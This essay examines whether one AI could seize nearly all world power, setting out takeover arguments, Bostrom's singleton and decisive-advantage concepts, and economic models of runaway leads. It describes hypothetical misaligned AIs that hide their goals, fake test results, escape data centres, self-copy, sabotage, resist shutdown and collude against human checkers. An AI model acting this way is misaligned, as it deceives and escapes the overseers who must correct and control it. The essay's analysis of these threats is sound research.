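# Could one AI capture nearly all power in the world, and would humans still be in control when it did?

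## The argument and its two alternatives

An AI takeover is an event, or a longer process, in which one or more AI systems gain control of the world against the will of humans, who cannot take it back. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies serious harm from AI systems, disagree about how likely this is, and much of their disagreement is about whether the AI would have strong rivals. Many arguments that a takeover is likely describe a single AI so far ahead that no other AI, company or state can stop it. Critics doubt that any AI will get that far ahead, and they see little reason for an AI with strong competitors to risk a fight for the whole world.

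### The standard argument

The argument starts from AI agents, which are systems that take many actions in a row to reach a goal, with little human direction. An agent is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. This can happen because developers train an agent by rewarding good behaviour rather than writing down its goals, and the goals it learns may only resemble the ones they had in mind.

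In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung argues that, given the speed of recent progress, it is practically possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100. He also argues that incentives and coordination failures make it likely that somebody will build it, and that giving such an AI the goals its designers want looks like a hard technical problem.

For the remaining step, from a misaligned AI to a disempowered humanity, most writers rely on instrumental convergence. This is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means, such as money, computing power and protection against shutdown, because those means help with almost any goal. The standard example is an AI that cares only about making paperclips. *AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of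 AI catastrophe, also uses this example. Such an AI would want to improve itself and gather resources, and it would hide its aims until it was nearly certain of winning. It would also have a reason to disempower humans, because they own resources and can switch machines off.

How much time rivals have to respond depends on takeoff, the passage from AI with roughly human abilities to AI far beyond them. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, distinguishes a hard takeoff (also called fast), which is swift and breaks with everything before it, from a soft (or slow) one, which is more incremental. MIRI points to the board game Go as a sign that AI can pass the human range quickly. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, though, and a program can practice against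 itself as often as its hardware allows, which it can't do in politics or war. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, expects a soft takeoff in which many parts of society advance together, but he does not rule out that a single project pulls far ahead.

### Gillen and Barnett's version

Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett give one of the fullest statements of the argument in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training powerful AI* (January 2024). They consider AI systems that can do new science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. Nobody can list the steps of such a project in advance, so people have to specify the task by its outcome, and the AI has to find its own way around obstacles that no one foresaw.

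Gillen and Barnett call an AI that can do this approximately consequentialist, meaning that its behaviour can be described as choosing actions for their results. Put roughly in mathematical terms, if a goal is consequentialist, anyone who knows a later state of the world learns nothing more about whether the goal was achieved by hearing which earlier actions led to that state. The mutual information between actions and success, given the state, is about zero. A rule such as "don't kill" is different because whether the agent kept it depends on the actions themselves.

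The next step in the argument is that the AI will very probably end up pursuing something its makers did not intend. Developers shape these systems based on their outward behaviour, and many different goals would produce the same behaviour during training. The AI also has to learn new facts and skills as it works, which takes it into situations unlike any it trained on.

The paper shows why people would find it difficult to supervise such an AI, using the example of an assistant that speeds up research thirtyfold. A researcher working twelve hours a day would direct 360 hours' worth of work. If the assistant divides this into four-hour tasks, the researcher has ninety a day to oversee, with eight minutes to understand each result and set the next task. Other AIs could help check the work, but Gillen and Barnett expect that strong checkers would be capable of siding with the AI they check,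 while weak ones would miss what they don't understand.

Only the last part of the paper deals with takeover itself. The authors argue that humans and a misaligned AI would compete for the same resources, and that the AI would have a strong incentive to disempower the people who might otherwise disempower it. They consider the objection that an AI might want too little to bother, and reply that a project like curing cancer requires fairly ambitious goals and that training is too imprecise to produce goals only as ambitious as the work requires. They also sketch a story in which an AI gains control of its data centre, fakes its test results, escapes, copies itself around the world and helps terrorist groups to release bioweapons. They acknowledge that such stories are too specific to be accurate. Still, no other AI obstructs it at any point in the story, which is a striking omission.

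The claim about science looks a little weaker now. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe* lists the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem among its examples of large scientific projects. A more recent commenter on the paper objects that AI systems have done serious mathematics without attempting anything like takeover. In his comments, however, Gillen accepts chess and formal proof as tasks for which designers can define success without mentioning the future of the real world. They cannot do that for a cancer treatment, which succeeds only if patients recover. Good conduct in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about the tasks that worry him most, though it does suggest that the paper's claim about science is too broad.

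### Matthew Barnett's objection

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes on the economics of AI and should not be confused with the paper's co-author, raised a different problem in the discussion under the paper. He supposed for the sake of argument that a misaligned AI would want power, but questioned whether it would therefore take over the world. That conclusion, he wrote, seems to presuppose that an AI will at some point go from "roughly powerless" to "basically a god". If abilities grow smoothly instead, AIs could spend a long time with some power while having to live alongside humans and other AIs, and compromise within a system of laws may then serve them better than war.

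The paper gives his reading some support. Gillen and Barnett expect that once a misaligned AI gains any ability to act on its own in the world, it will be too late for humans to do anything about it. That threshold is very low, and it is hard to defend unless the AI's power grows enormously soon afterwards.

Matthew Barnett went on to say what would persuade him. Set out as premises, his demand looks like this:

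1. Some capable AI agents will be misaligned, and more power would help them to reach their goals.
2. This alone does not lead to takeover, because an agent with strong rivals may do better by compromising with them.
3. *The first alternative.* One AI agent captures essentially all power and so no longer has to compete with anyone.
4. *The timing clause.* Humans still control events up to that point.
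5. *The second alternative.* An AI attempts takeover although it cannot capture all power and faces rivals, human and artificial.
6. *Conclusion.* An argument for AI takeover must establish either premises 3 and 4 together, or premise 5.

He includes the timing clause because he regards a later transition as a problem for humanity's AI successors, a view many of his opponents would reject. The clause makes the first alternative considerably harder to establish. Someone could be right that a single AI will one day dominate everything and still fail to meet the demand, if humans had stopped running the world long before then.

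The second alternative is also incomplete, because Matthew Barnett asks only for a reason to think that an AI would be motivated to try to take over, and an attempt can fail. Anyone who uses this alternative to argue that an AI would take over also has to show that the attempt would have a fair chance of success. A failed attempt might kill a great many people, but humans would still be in control afterwards.

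The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sees much the same weak point. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he writes that the classic arguments get much of their force from the assumption that AIs could take over easily. Without that assumption, an AI deciding whether to seek power has to weigh the chance of failure and what it could gain by behaving well.

### The authors' reply

The authors answered that they had not meant to rely on a sudden jump. They agreed that an AI able to automate science would not hold all the power at first. It would comply with whatever system kept it in check, whether technical controls or ordinary law, or it would appear to comply while it delayed, sabotaged and picked up skills. It would break the rules once it could do so safely. Gillen adds elsewhere that the AIs he has in mind resemble the staff of a leading AI laboratory, perhaps a bit smarter and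 much faster, and that they could not easily take over. The paper's section on catastrophe begins after control has failed, when the AI is free to enlarge and improve itself.

This is a fair answer to the charge about a jump, because ability can grow steadily while conduct changes overnight. An agent waiting for the right moment looks cooperative until it acts. *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on smooth and abrupt change in AI, similarly distinguishes a true step from a very steep slope, which looks the same from a distance. A steady build-up can also end in an all-or-nothing result. In the online debate *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* ("foom" is slang for an extremely fast takeoff), one participant compares alignment to the seals on the space shuttle Challenger, which either held back the hot gas or let it through. Another replies that AI might turn out like this, but that the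 possibility alone doesn't justify a confident prediction of disaster.

However, an AI that waits until it can safely break the law still has rivals, because it must contend with everyone who enforces the law, and in a world full of capable AIs some of the enforcers will be AIs too. It is safe only if it outmatches all of them, which brings back the first alternative, or if enough of them take its side. Gillen has since said that the paper's section on catastrophe was probably unnecessary. The paper may well not need that section to explain why alignment is hard, but it is the section that matters for Matthew Barnett's question.

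### Do the two alternatives cover every case?

In their reply, the authors themselves raised one case that fits badly, a coalition of AIs. Misaligned AIs could share the world's resources with humans, or they could collude to disempower humans and divide the resources among themselves. The authors saw no strong reason for AIs that could jointly take over to trade much with humans. Matthew Barnett expects some AIs eventually to coordinate far better than people do, but he doubts that they would form a natural bloc against all humans.

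A coalition so tight that its members acted as a single decision-maker would amount to one agent, and the first alternative would apply. A loose alliance looks more like the second alternative, since each member takes a risk and must watch its partners as well as its enemies. The authors offered collusion as partial support for the second alternative. But most plausible coalitions lie somewhere in between, and neither alternative covers whether the AIs would cooperate. That could remain unknown even if we knew exactly how far each AI was ahead of the next.

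Humans might also lose control without any AI trying to take it. Another participant in the discussion under the paper described a world in which many AIs slowly take over the economy. These AIs generally obey the law, so far as other AIs enforce it, but care about humans roughly as much as humans care about flies. Humans would end up with almost nothing to bargain with. Matthew Barnett replied that humans could still live on capital and pensions, as retirees do now, and that AIs would have their own reasons to want stable laws.

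Whether such a slide counts as takeover depends on how one reads "against the will of humans", because people might agree to every step and still object to the result. Gillen and Barnett's idea of catastrophe is broad enough to include such a slide, since it covers total loss of control of the future as well as extinction. But when Matthew Barnett raised the case of a future in which AIs own 99.99% of the universe and humans are far richer than today, one of the two authors agreed that it would be misleading to define catastrophe to include futures in which everyone is better off in every way.

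So the dilemma covers the possibilities reasonably well for a single AI that tries to seize the world, but it leaves out some of the ways humans could lose control of it.

### What would count as evidence

Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. The most useful evidence about misalignment comes from observing AI agents on long projects with real consequences, especially when an agent has reason to believe nobody is watching.

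The first alternative is more plausible if AI speeds up AI research enough for the front-runner to pull away, and less plausible if competitors keep catching up by copying or by making the same discoveries themselves. Even with a large and lasting lead in software, an AI might not be able to gain command of factories, armies and governments. The timing clause depends on who makes the decisions during this period. If AI systems already ran most laboratories, companies and ministries, and people could no longer stop or replace them, one AI might still capture everything, but it would not be taking control from humans.

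The relevant theory for the second alternative is that of war and bargaining, which examines why parties sometimes fight when a deal would leave both better off. Experiments can also help by giving an AI a choice between a permitted route to its goal and a riskier forbidden one. To study a coalition, researchers would have to test whether AIs cover for one another when people set them to check each other's work. Gradual loss of control requires no misconduct by any AI, so tests of AI behaviour cannot rule it out. Researchers would have to look at how much income, military force and political say people keep as machines take over more of the work.

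## What it means for one agent to hold nearly all power

The first alternative in Matthew Barnett's demand is that one AI agent captures essentially all power. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's terms, a singleton is a world order with one decision-maker at the top, and a decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to create one.

### Singletons

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, whether from outside or from within. It could also effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. Both powers are required, so an empire that ran the whole world but could fall to a coup would not be a singleton, and neither would a state that was safe from attack but had no say beyond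 its borders.

Under this definition, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a machine so powerful that nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also describes a moral code that enforces itself by requiring its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents follow the code and can check who else does, outsiders gain by joining, and eventually everyone may join. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate all of world society, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton, even though nobody is in charge.

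A singleton also "need not be monolithic" and can contain a huge number of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent machine, one far more intelligent than humans, might rule almost unnoticed by enforcing a few background conditions and leaving everything else alone. So an AI could hold all the power that matters while humans still ran most shops, schools and town councils.

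Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international institutions. This claim is much weaker than the first alternative, because it would be true even if people built a world federation over several centuries and no AI took over. But he also describes a route that fits the first alternative well, in which an agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI and uses it to stop others from catching up.

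### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom defined "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his definition, which requires technological and other advantages sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". People who use the term often conflate four things: being the most capable agent, holding most of the resources, being able to dominate the world, and having already done so.

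The most capable agent may be only slightly ahead of its rivals. In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, Takahashi (2018) sets a stricter standard than Bostrom, requiring the agent to have effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. He argues that a slight edge in prediction and speed falls well short of this, because on many problems the work grows much faster than the size of the problem. Suppose that predicting a rival's behaviour involves *n* interacting factors and takes 2ⁿ steps. An agent with a thousand times its rival's computing power can then handle only about ten more factors, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. But if the work grew only as *n*², it could handle about thirty-two times as many factors as its rival.

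A large advantage in wealth and weapons doesn't guarantee control. Mateusz, in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, points out that the United States failed to get the political results it wanted from its wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, although it was far stronger than its opponents. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose small population has stone-age technology and has violently rejected every attempt at contact. These examples are weaker evidence about AI than they seem. Industrial countries have little to gain from North Sentinel, as Mateusz acknowledges, and he is asking whether a state could impose its will by morally acceptable means. A misaligned AI might not care whether its means were acceptable.

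Being able to dominate is also different from doing so. The United States did not conquer the world when it alone had usable atomic weapons. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made this easy. They use a newer definition of decisive strategic advantage, under which the holder can secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that such an advantage is possible, partly because the holder would have to reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to a bearable level.

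Patell and Guest also consider rivals who expect an American advantage to be temporary. On a strict reading of Patell and Guest's definition, such an advantage would not be decisive. Whether a temporary lead is enough for takeover depends on what the leader does with it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a leader that forcibly stops all other AI programs, making its dominance permanent. A one-year lead could be enough for that. The same work expresses doubt that a state that won this way would stay stable at home, so the winner might still lack Bostrom's protection against threats from within.

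### A working test

In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale finds Bostrom's account too vague to apply and proposes a test. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it can, on its own, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than it has while continuing to develop its own, and would plausibly be willing to do so. Pimpale reasons that such an actor will eventually dominate the world, even if AI takes months or years to become superintelligent.

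The condition about willingness departs from Bostrom, who distinguishes having the advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale gives the example of a bioweapon that would kill 99% of humanity and spare a chosen few. A terrorist group might consider using it but a democracy would not, so the weapon could give a decisive advantage only to the terrorists.

An AI's willingness matters too, since there may be things that even a misaligned AI wouldn't do to gain power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) suggests that developers might remove a system's tendency to harm humans directly while it went on seeking power in other ways. The first alternative is clearer if ability and willingness are considered separately, because ability depends largely on the strength of the opposition, and willingness on the goals and limits that the AI acquired in training.

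Whether an AI has a decisive advantage depends on whom it faces and when. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Similarly, an AI that could defeat every present-day defence might fail against defenders with AI almost as good as itself. Carlsmith expects that by the time such systems exist, the world will have much better tools for detecting and resisting misbehaving AI, some of them AI themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the assumption that an actor gains a decisive advantage if it controls AGI (AI at least as good as the best humans at every kind of mental work) "while competitors do not", a condition that also makes the advantage relative to rivals.

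### Destroying and ruling

Destroying a civilization is easier than ruling one, because an attacker has to succeed only once and may not need to survive, while a ruler has to keep things running and withstand every later attack. An AI that killed most of humanity and stopped running when the power grid failed would not have achieved world domination.

Sotala therefore introduced a weaker notion, the major strategic advantage. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) defines it as an advantage "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He has in mind cases such as an AI that acts too early, on a plan that kills hundreds of millions of people but does not give it control of the world. The chapter it summarises, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, argues that such dangerous abilities could appear long before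 superintelligence, even in AI with a narrow range of skills.

An AI with a major strategic advantage could do terrible damage even if its advantage weren't decisive, so someone who doubts that any AI will gain a decisive advantage may still have good reason to fear a catastrophe. But a major advantage doesn't amount to holding nearly all power. An AI that has one may be in a strong bargaining position, but it still has to deal with whoever could strike back.

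### Disempowerment without a single winner

Carlsmith argues that the main danger is nearly all humans permanently losing power, "whether at the hands of one AI system, or many". He compares humans in that situation to chimpanzees today. No single person or institution rules the world, but humans collectively still decide what happens to chimpanzees. Similarly, many misaligned AIs of similar strength could compete and cooperate with one another while humans had no part in it.

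Carlsmith would consider the human position tenuous if nearly all of the most capable AI systems were seeking power in ways nobody intended, and if those systems were driving and controlling most scientific, technological and economic growth. Neither condition requires one AI to be far ahead of the others. He also does not assume a fast takeoff, or one that leaves a single actor with much stronger AI than everyone else.

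Humanity would be disempowered if one misaligned AI captured everything, but it could also be disempowered while several AIs were still competing. And a single winner does not always mean disempowerment, since a democratic world republic would be a singleton with humans in charge. Matthew Barnett can therefore reasonably demand a single winner only from arguments that depend on an AI having no rivals, and Carlsmith's does not.

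The argument from many AIs, though, requires nearly all the most capable systems to be misaligned, leaving people with almost no equally capable AI on their side. That is a strong assumption. The comparison with chimpanzees is also loose. Carlsmith calls the broader argument from their fate "far from airtight", and notes that humans can shape the AIs they build, whereas chimpanzees did not deliberately shape humans. Humans also own land and write laws, which chimpanzees never did. Anyone who expects takeover by many AIs therefore has to explain why alignment would fail so widely, and why competition among the AIs would not give humans a chance to bargain.

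### Four test cases

A country that produced 60% of the world's output would produce one and a half times as much as all other countries combined, but some of those countries would have nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear deterrence keeps even states with very powerful technology from imposing their political preferences on weaker adversaries. Unless the country could overcome that deterrent, it could not force the others to stop developing technology, so it would fail Pimpale's test. Its lead might help it grow faster still, until no other country could catch up, but its share of output in one year doesn't show whether that would happen.

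A majority of output may not be necessary, either. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* by KatjaGrace (2014), members of an online reading group on Bostrom's book discussed the claim that a project with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One commenter thought this too strict, because a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a 10,000-fold gain would bring the project to ten trillion dollars, still a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought that an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets taken by force than to start stealing the world's resources itself.

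His point about force applies to an AI that controls only the supply of new computer chips. Chip factories are large, expensive and impossible to hide, and a government with an army could seize them. The AI seems to do well on Pimpale's test, since it could refuse chips to every other AI developer and keep them for its own improvement. Takahashi names control of most computing resources as one route to a decisive advantage, though he thinks it would require many stringent conditions. But rivals would still have the chips they had already bought, and much other technology would continue to advance without new ones. The AI would have a great deal of leverage for as long as others tolerated its control. It would come close to holding all power only if it could defend the factories, or if it could use its lead to gain some other means of defence before anyone seized them or built new ones.

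A million copies of one model could count as one agent under Bostrom's definition, which allows for many parts. That depends on whether something, such as a shared goal or a common procedure, resolves conflicts among the copies, and on whether any group of them could break away and threaten the rest. Identical copies may not share goals in the relevant sense, particularly if they work for different people. Carlsmith expects that copies might coordinate and share information much better than human groups do.

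Takahashi argues that extra copies can add only a limited amount. Signals cannot travel faster than light, and no network can guarantee that all its parts have the same information, always respond and keep working when connections fail. But light can travel halfway around the Earth in less than a tenth of a second, so this limit would matter much more in a contest with other fast AIs than in one with humans. A million copies that act as one may still hold very little power. If they answer customers' questions on machines that other people can switch off, they control less than the machines' owners do.

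In the last case, two AIs have disempowered humanity and divided the world by treaty. Neither AI alone is a singleton, because the other is an independent power within reach. Similarly, Bostrom says that a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies nearby. Whether the two AIs together form a singleton depends on how binding the treaty is. Pimpale argues that a treaty creating a single international AI project and punishing countries that defect would give the project's collective leadership a decisive advantage. If the AIs' treaty were that binding, they would count as one agent, as any tight coalition does, but they would still be rivals if either could break it. Humans would have lost control in both versions, but only the binding treaty would satisfy the first alternative.

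### A criterion for essentially all power

The cases suggest a criterion based on Bostrom's two powers. An agent holds essentially all power if both of these statements are true:

1. No other agent, and no coalition that could realistically form, can remove it, stop it or develop the means to do so later. This includes coalitions among its own parts.
2. It can decide any matter that it considers important, anywhere in the world, without having to offer others something in return.

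Humans count as other agents here, so an AI that its operators can shut down does not hold nearly all power, however much of the economy it runs. The word "essentially" allows for people who remain independent but can't interfere. The islanders of North Sentinel, for example, could keep refusing visitors without affecting whether someone else ruled the world.

Applying the criterion means listing the parties that might resist, such as nuclear-armed states, other AI developers, data centre staff and any faction within the agent itself. The next step is to ask whether each could stop the agent, alone or with others, and if not, how long it would need to become able to. If even one could stop it, the agent still has a competitor, and Matthew Barnett's question of why it would not prefer a compromise still applies.

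## How an early lead could grow into dominance

No AI, company or country comes close to holding essentially all power today. To reach that point, an agent that starts out only somewhat ahead would have to keep extending its lead until nobody could stop it. It might do this by force, but several writers have studied how it could do so without force, by growing faster than everyone else until their resources hardly matter compared with its own.

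### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, which means by about the same percentage every year. If two economies grow at the same rate, their relative size never changes. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and if both double every thirty years, it will still be about eight times as large a century from now.

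The ratio between two economies rises only if the larger one also grows by a higher percentage. An economy can use its output to build more machines, but it can't quickly make more workers. AI and robots that could do all human work would remove this limit. A country could then use its output to add more labour, which would produce more output, and its growth rate would keep rising, a pattern called superexponential growth.

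A simple version is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* · *Y*₀ · *t*)

Here *Y*₀ is the starting size, *t* is time, and *k* sets how much the growth rate rises with size. Suppose two economies start at sizes 2 and 1, both with *k* = 0.05. At first the larger one grows at 10% per unit of time and the smaller one at 5%.

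| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 | 92% |
| 9.8 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 98% |

Most of the change in the ratio comes just before *t* = 10, when the formula gives the larger economy an infinite size. That is impossible, so real growth would have to depart from the formula before then. If a shortage of energy or materials stopped the acceleration at *t* = 5, the ratio would rise only from 2 to 3.

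The smaller economy is always as large as the larger one was ten units of time earlier. This delay stays constant even as the difference in their sizes grows without limit.

### Could one country outgrow all the others?

Tom Davidson uses the hyperbolic formula in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative. He asks whether the country that leads in AI could grow to produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone. For that to happen, economies would eventually have to double every couple of years or faster. Davidson thinks doubling times of a few weeks are plausible at the limits of technology, though he notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much. He considers four objections to his argument but leaves aside whether other countries would use force against the leader.

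One argument starts from the claim that countries that trade extensively grow as a single unit, so the relevant comparison is between trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while everyone else continued, the others would form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can stop trading with the others without falling behind.

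Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that level, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. He calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The American share is already about a quarter, so it can't grow eightfold. The comparison only works for the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3. Britain also started from a very small share and never came near half of world output, so its rise is fairly weak evidence that a country could get that far. It would be easier for a bloc than for a single country, since the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

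The next objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a country that stopped trading would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson replies that the leader could withstand the loss of trade. If ending trade cut every country's output to a third, a leader that had produced more than half of the world's total would still produce more than half. If its economy doubled every year or every week, it would soon recover the lost output. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw in order to negotiate terms that preserved its lead.

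This reply depends heavily on the assumption that everyone loses equally. Suppose the leader has 60 units of output and the rest of the world has 40. If the leader's output falls to a third while the others keep two thirds of theirs, the leader is left with 20 units and the others with about 27. Under the same hyperbolic formula, the leader would then fall further behind. A country that led in AI but imported its chipmaking equipment could well be in this position.

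The third objection, which Davidson finds fairly convincing, is diffusion, the spread of the leader's technology to others through trade, copying, leaks, spying or independent rediscovery. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader had to make, which is partly why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century. AI has spread in the same way. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model with the help of training techniques from American companies. Davidson thinks that even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance rose with computation per question, made such systems much easier to reproduce.

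If a government tried to keep new technology at home, its own companies would still want to sell it abroad. Davidson imagines an American AI telling workers in Germany how to build advanced robots with existing German machines. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, so trades like this would be extremely profitable, and several American AI companies would compete to make them. Those robots could then build the next generation in Germany. To prevent this, the government would have to forbid sales that made its own citizens richer. Davidson thinks it might do so if a small group seized power and wanted to dominate the world, or if a bloc of allies extended today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

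Finally, a bloc that outgrew everyone else would set a dangerous precedent for its own members. If a hundred people had equal shares of the economy, fifty-one of them could outgrow the other forty-nine by trading only with one another. Twenty-six of the fifty-one could then do the same to the remaining twenty-five. People who foresaw this might choose not to form a bloc at all. Davidson answers that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, that its members might use AI to make binding commitments, or that they might take the risk. A single country has the further advantage of a government that can stop its regions from breaking away.

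The argument holds only if the leader has more than half of world output, accepts some temporary losses, acts as a single unit and blocks diffusion. Davidson considers this possible but is unsure whether diffusion would prevent it.

Even if a country pulled ahead in this way, it might lose its lead once technology approached its physical limits, because it would stop growing while others caught up. Davidson suggests that it could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output that took 90% of the solar system's energy would keep its share after its technical advantage had gone. It is less clear whether a country with 60% could take nearly everything, since the others would have strong reasons to object.

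### A single company

Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world, which he finds unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by being the first to automate AI research, then buying most of the world's computing power, lobbying for favourable regulation or even sabotaging competitors. It would then control nearly all the world's mental work, adjusted for quality. But most production also needs machines, buildings and vehicles, and the company would own very few of these.

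The company would therefore have to race to acquire physical capital before a competitor matched its AI. The world's stock of productive capital is worth about 400 trillion dollars, far too much to buy. Davidson supposes, generously, that the company acquires 1 trillion dollars' worth and then has nine months left before a competitor catches up. If its factories and robots could double every month, nine doublings would turn 1 trillion dollars' worth into 512 trillion, more than the rest of the world has.

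But he expects capital to double about once a year after AGI. At that rate, the company would have about $1.7 trillion in capital after nine months and would need more than eight years to reach $400 trillion, even if no one else's capital grew. To reach $400 trillion within a lead of only six months, its capital would have to double roughly every three weeks.

Davidson later added a note saying he now thinks the calculation should start after a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI's improvements to AI software speed up further improvements without any need for more chips. This would make the company's chances look better, because it would by then have far more capable AI to design its factories. A commenter also pointed out that the doubling time need not be one month from the start. If each doubling made the next one faster, so that the pace doubled after every three doublings,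 the company could start with one doubling every 2.4 months. In the discussion that followed, Davidson said he would still bet against the company, though less confidently.

The company would have to grow all this time without the government intervening. A government would have strong reasons to intervene, because factories that can make robots can generally make weapons too.

### How a lead can widen without an intelligence explosion

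A country might also pull ahead without AI that improves itself. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models two economic blocs, a leader and a follower. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if feedback within the economy widens its lead until no policy would let the follower catch up in the time that matters strategically.

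Sytsma follows three gaps between the blocs. One is in technology, meaning how good their AI is. Another is in deployment, meaning how much of it they put to work. The last is in hardware, such as chips and data centres. He measures the gaps in logarithms, so that a gap of zero means the blocs are level and a gap of 0.5 means the leader is about 65% ahead. Once any outside head start has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the technology gap Δ*x* and the deployment gap Δ*z* change at these rates:

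- rate of change of Δ*x* = λₓ · Δ*x* + β · Δ*z*
- rate of change of Δ*z* = ρ · Δ*x* + λ_z · Δ*z*

The two λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative λ means the follower tends to catch up. For example, a λₓ of −0.14 halves the technology gap about every five years. β is how much developers learn from wide use of their AI, and ρ is how strongly better AI encourages wider use.

Suppose that both λ terms are negative, so that each gap would close by itself. For a given technology gap, the deployment gap tends to settle where the two parts of its equation cancel out, which is at ρ · Δ*x* divided by the size of λ_z. Putting this into the equation for technology gives the condition under which the technology gap widens:

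β · ρ > λₓ · λ_z

The left side is the strength of the loop in which use improves the AI and a better AI leads to more use. The right side is the strength of the forces that close the gaps, and it is positive because it is the product of two negative numbers. If both λ terms are −0.2, the right side is 0.04. The follower then catches up if β and ρ are both 0.1, which makes the left side 0.01, but the leader pulls away if both are 0.3, which makes it 0.09.

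A shortage of hardware interrupts this loop, because the leader can't run as much AI as it wants. But the leader can spend its extra income on chips and data centres, which lets it use more AI, learn more and earn more. If this investment is strong enough, the shortage protects the leader, since the poorer follower can't afford to build as much. Slow financial markets don't stop either loop. When hardware is plentiful, they only delay when a lead in technology produces a lead in income.

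### What the simulations found

Sytsma had little evidence for many of these quantities, so he ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and let investment respond to productivity quickly or slowly.

The blocs converged in about 20% of the runs, almost regardless of the head start. In about half of all runs, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years, which from an equal start would require the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. The share of runs with such a gap ranged from 39%, for a three-month head start and slow investment, to 62%, for a two-year head start and fast investment. In the remaining runs the lead was growing, but usually only slightly, and after twenty years the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

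In the model, an intelligence explosion corresponds to a positive λₓ, which means that a lead in technology enlarges itself. An intelligence explosion was present in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, and these runs took about ten years on average to get there. Of the 82 runs that reached the gap without one, 80 did so mainly because of investment in hardware, and two because of the loop between use and learning alone. Sytsma's simulations therefore show that a country could win overwhelmingly without an intelligence explosion, but this rarely happened.

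The cause of the gap also affected how well the follower could limit it. Sytsma tested a policy in which the follower acted once the leader was five times as rich, for instance by restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and slowing its construction of new hardware. In runs without an intelligence explosion, the strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap 93% of the time. With an intelligence explosion, it did so in fewer than 12% of cases and otherwise delayed the gap by little more than a year.

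### Why these shares are not probabilities

The leader pulls away in 80% of runs and dominates in 50%, but these shares depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew his numbers, so they are not estimates of how likely those outcomes are. The range for λₓ matters most. He drew it uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws were positive, which made progress self-reinforcing in those runs by construction. With the other ranges he chose, a positive λₓ always makes the blocs diverge.

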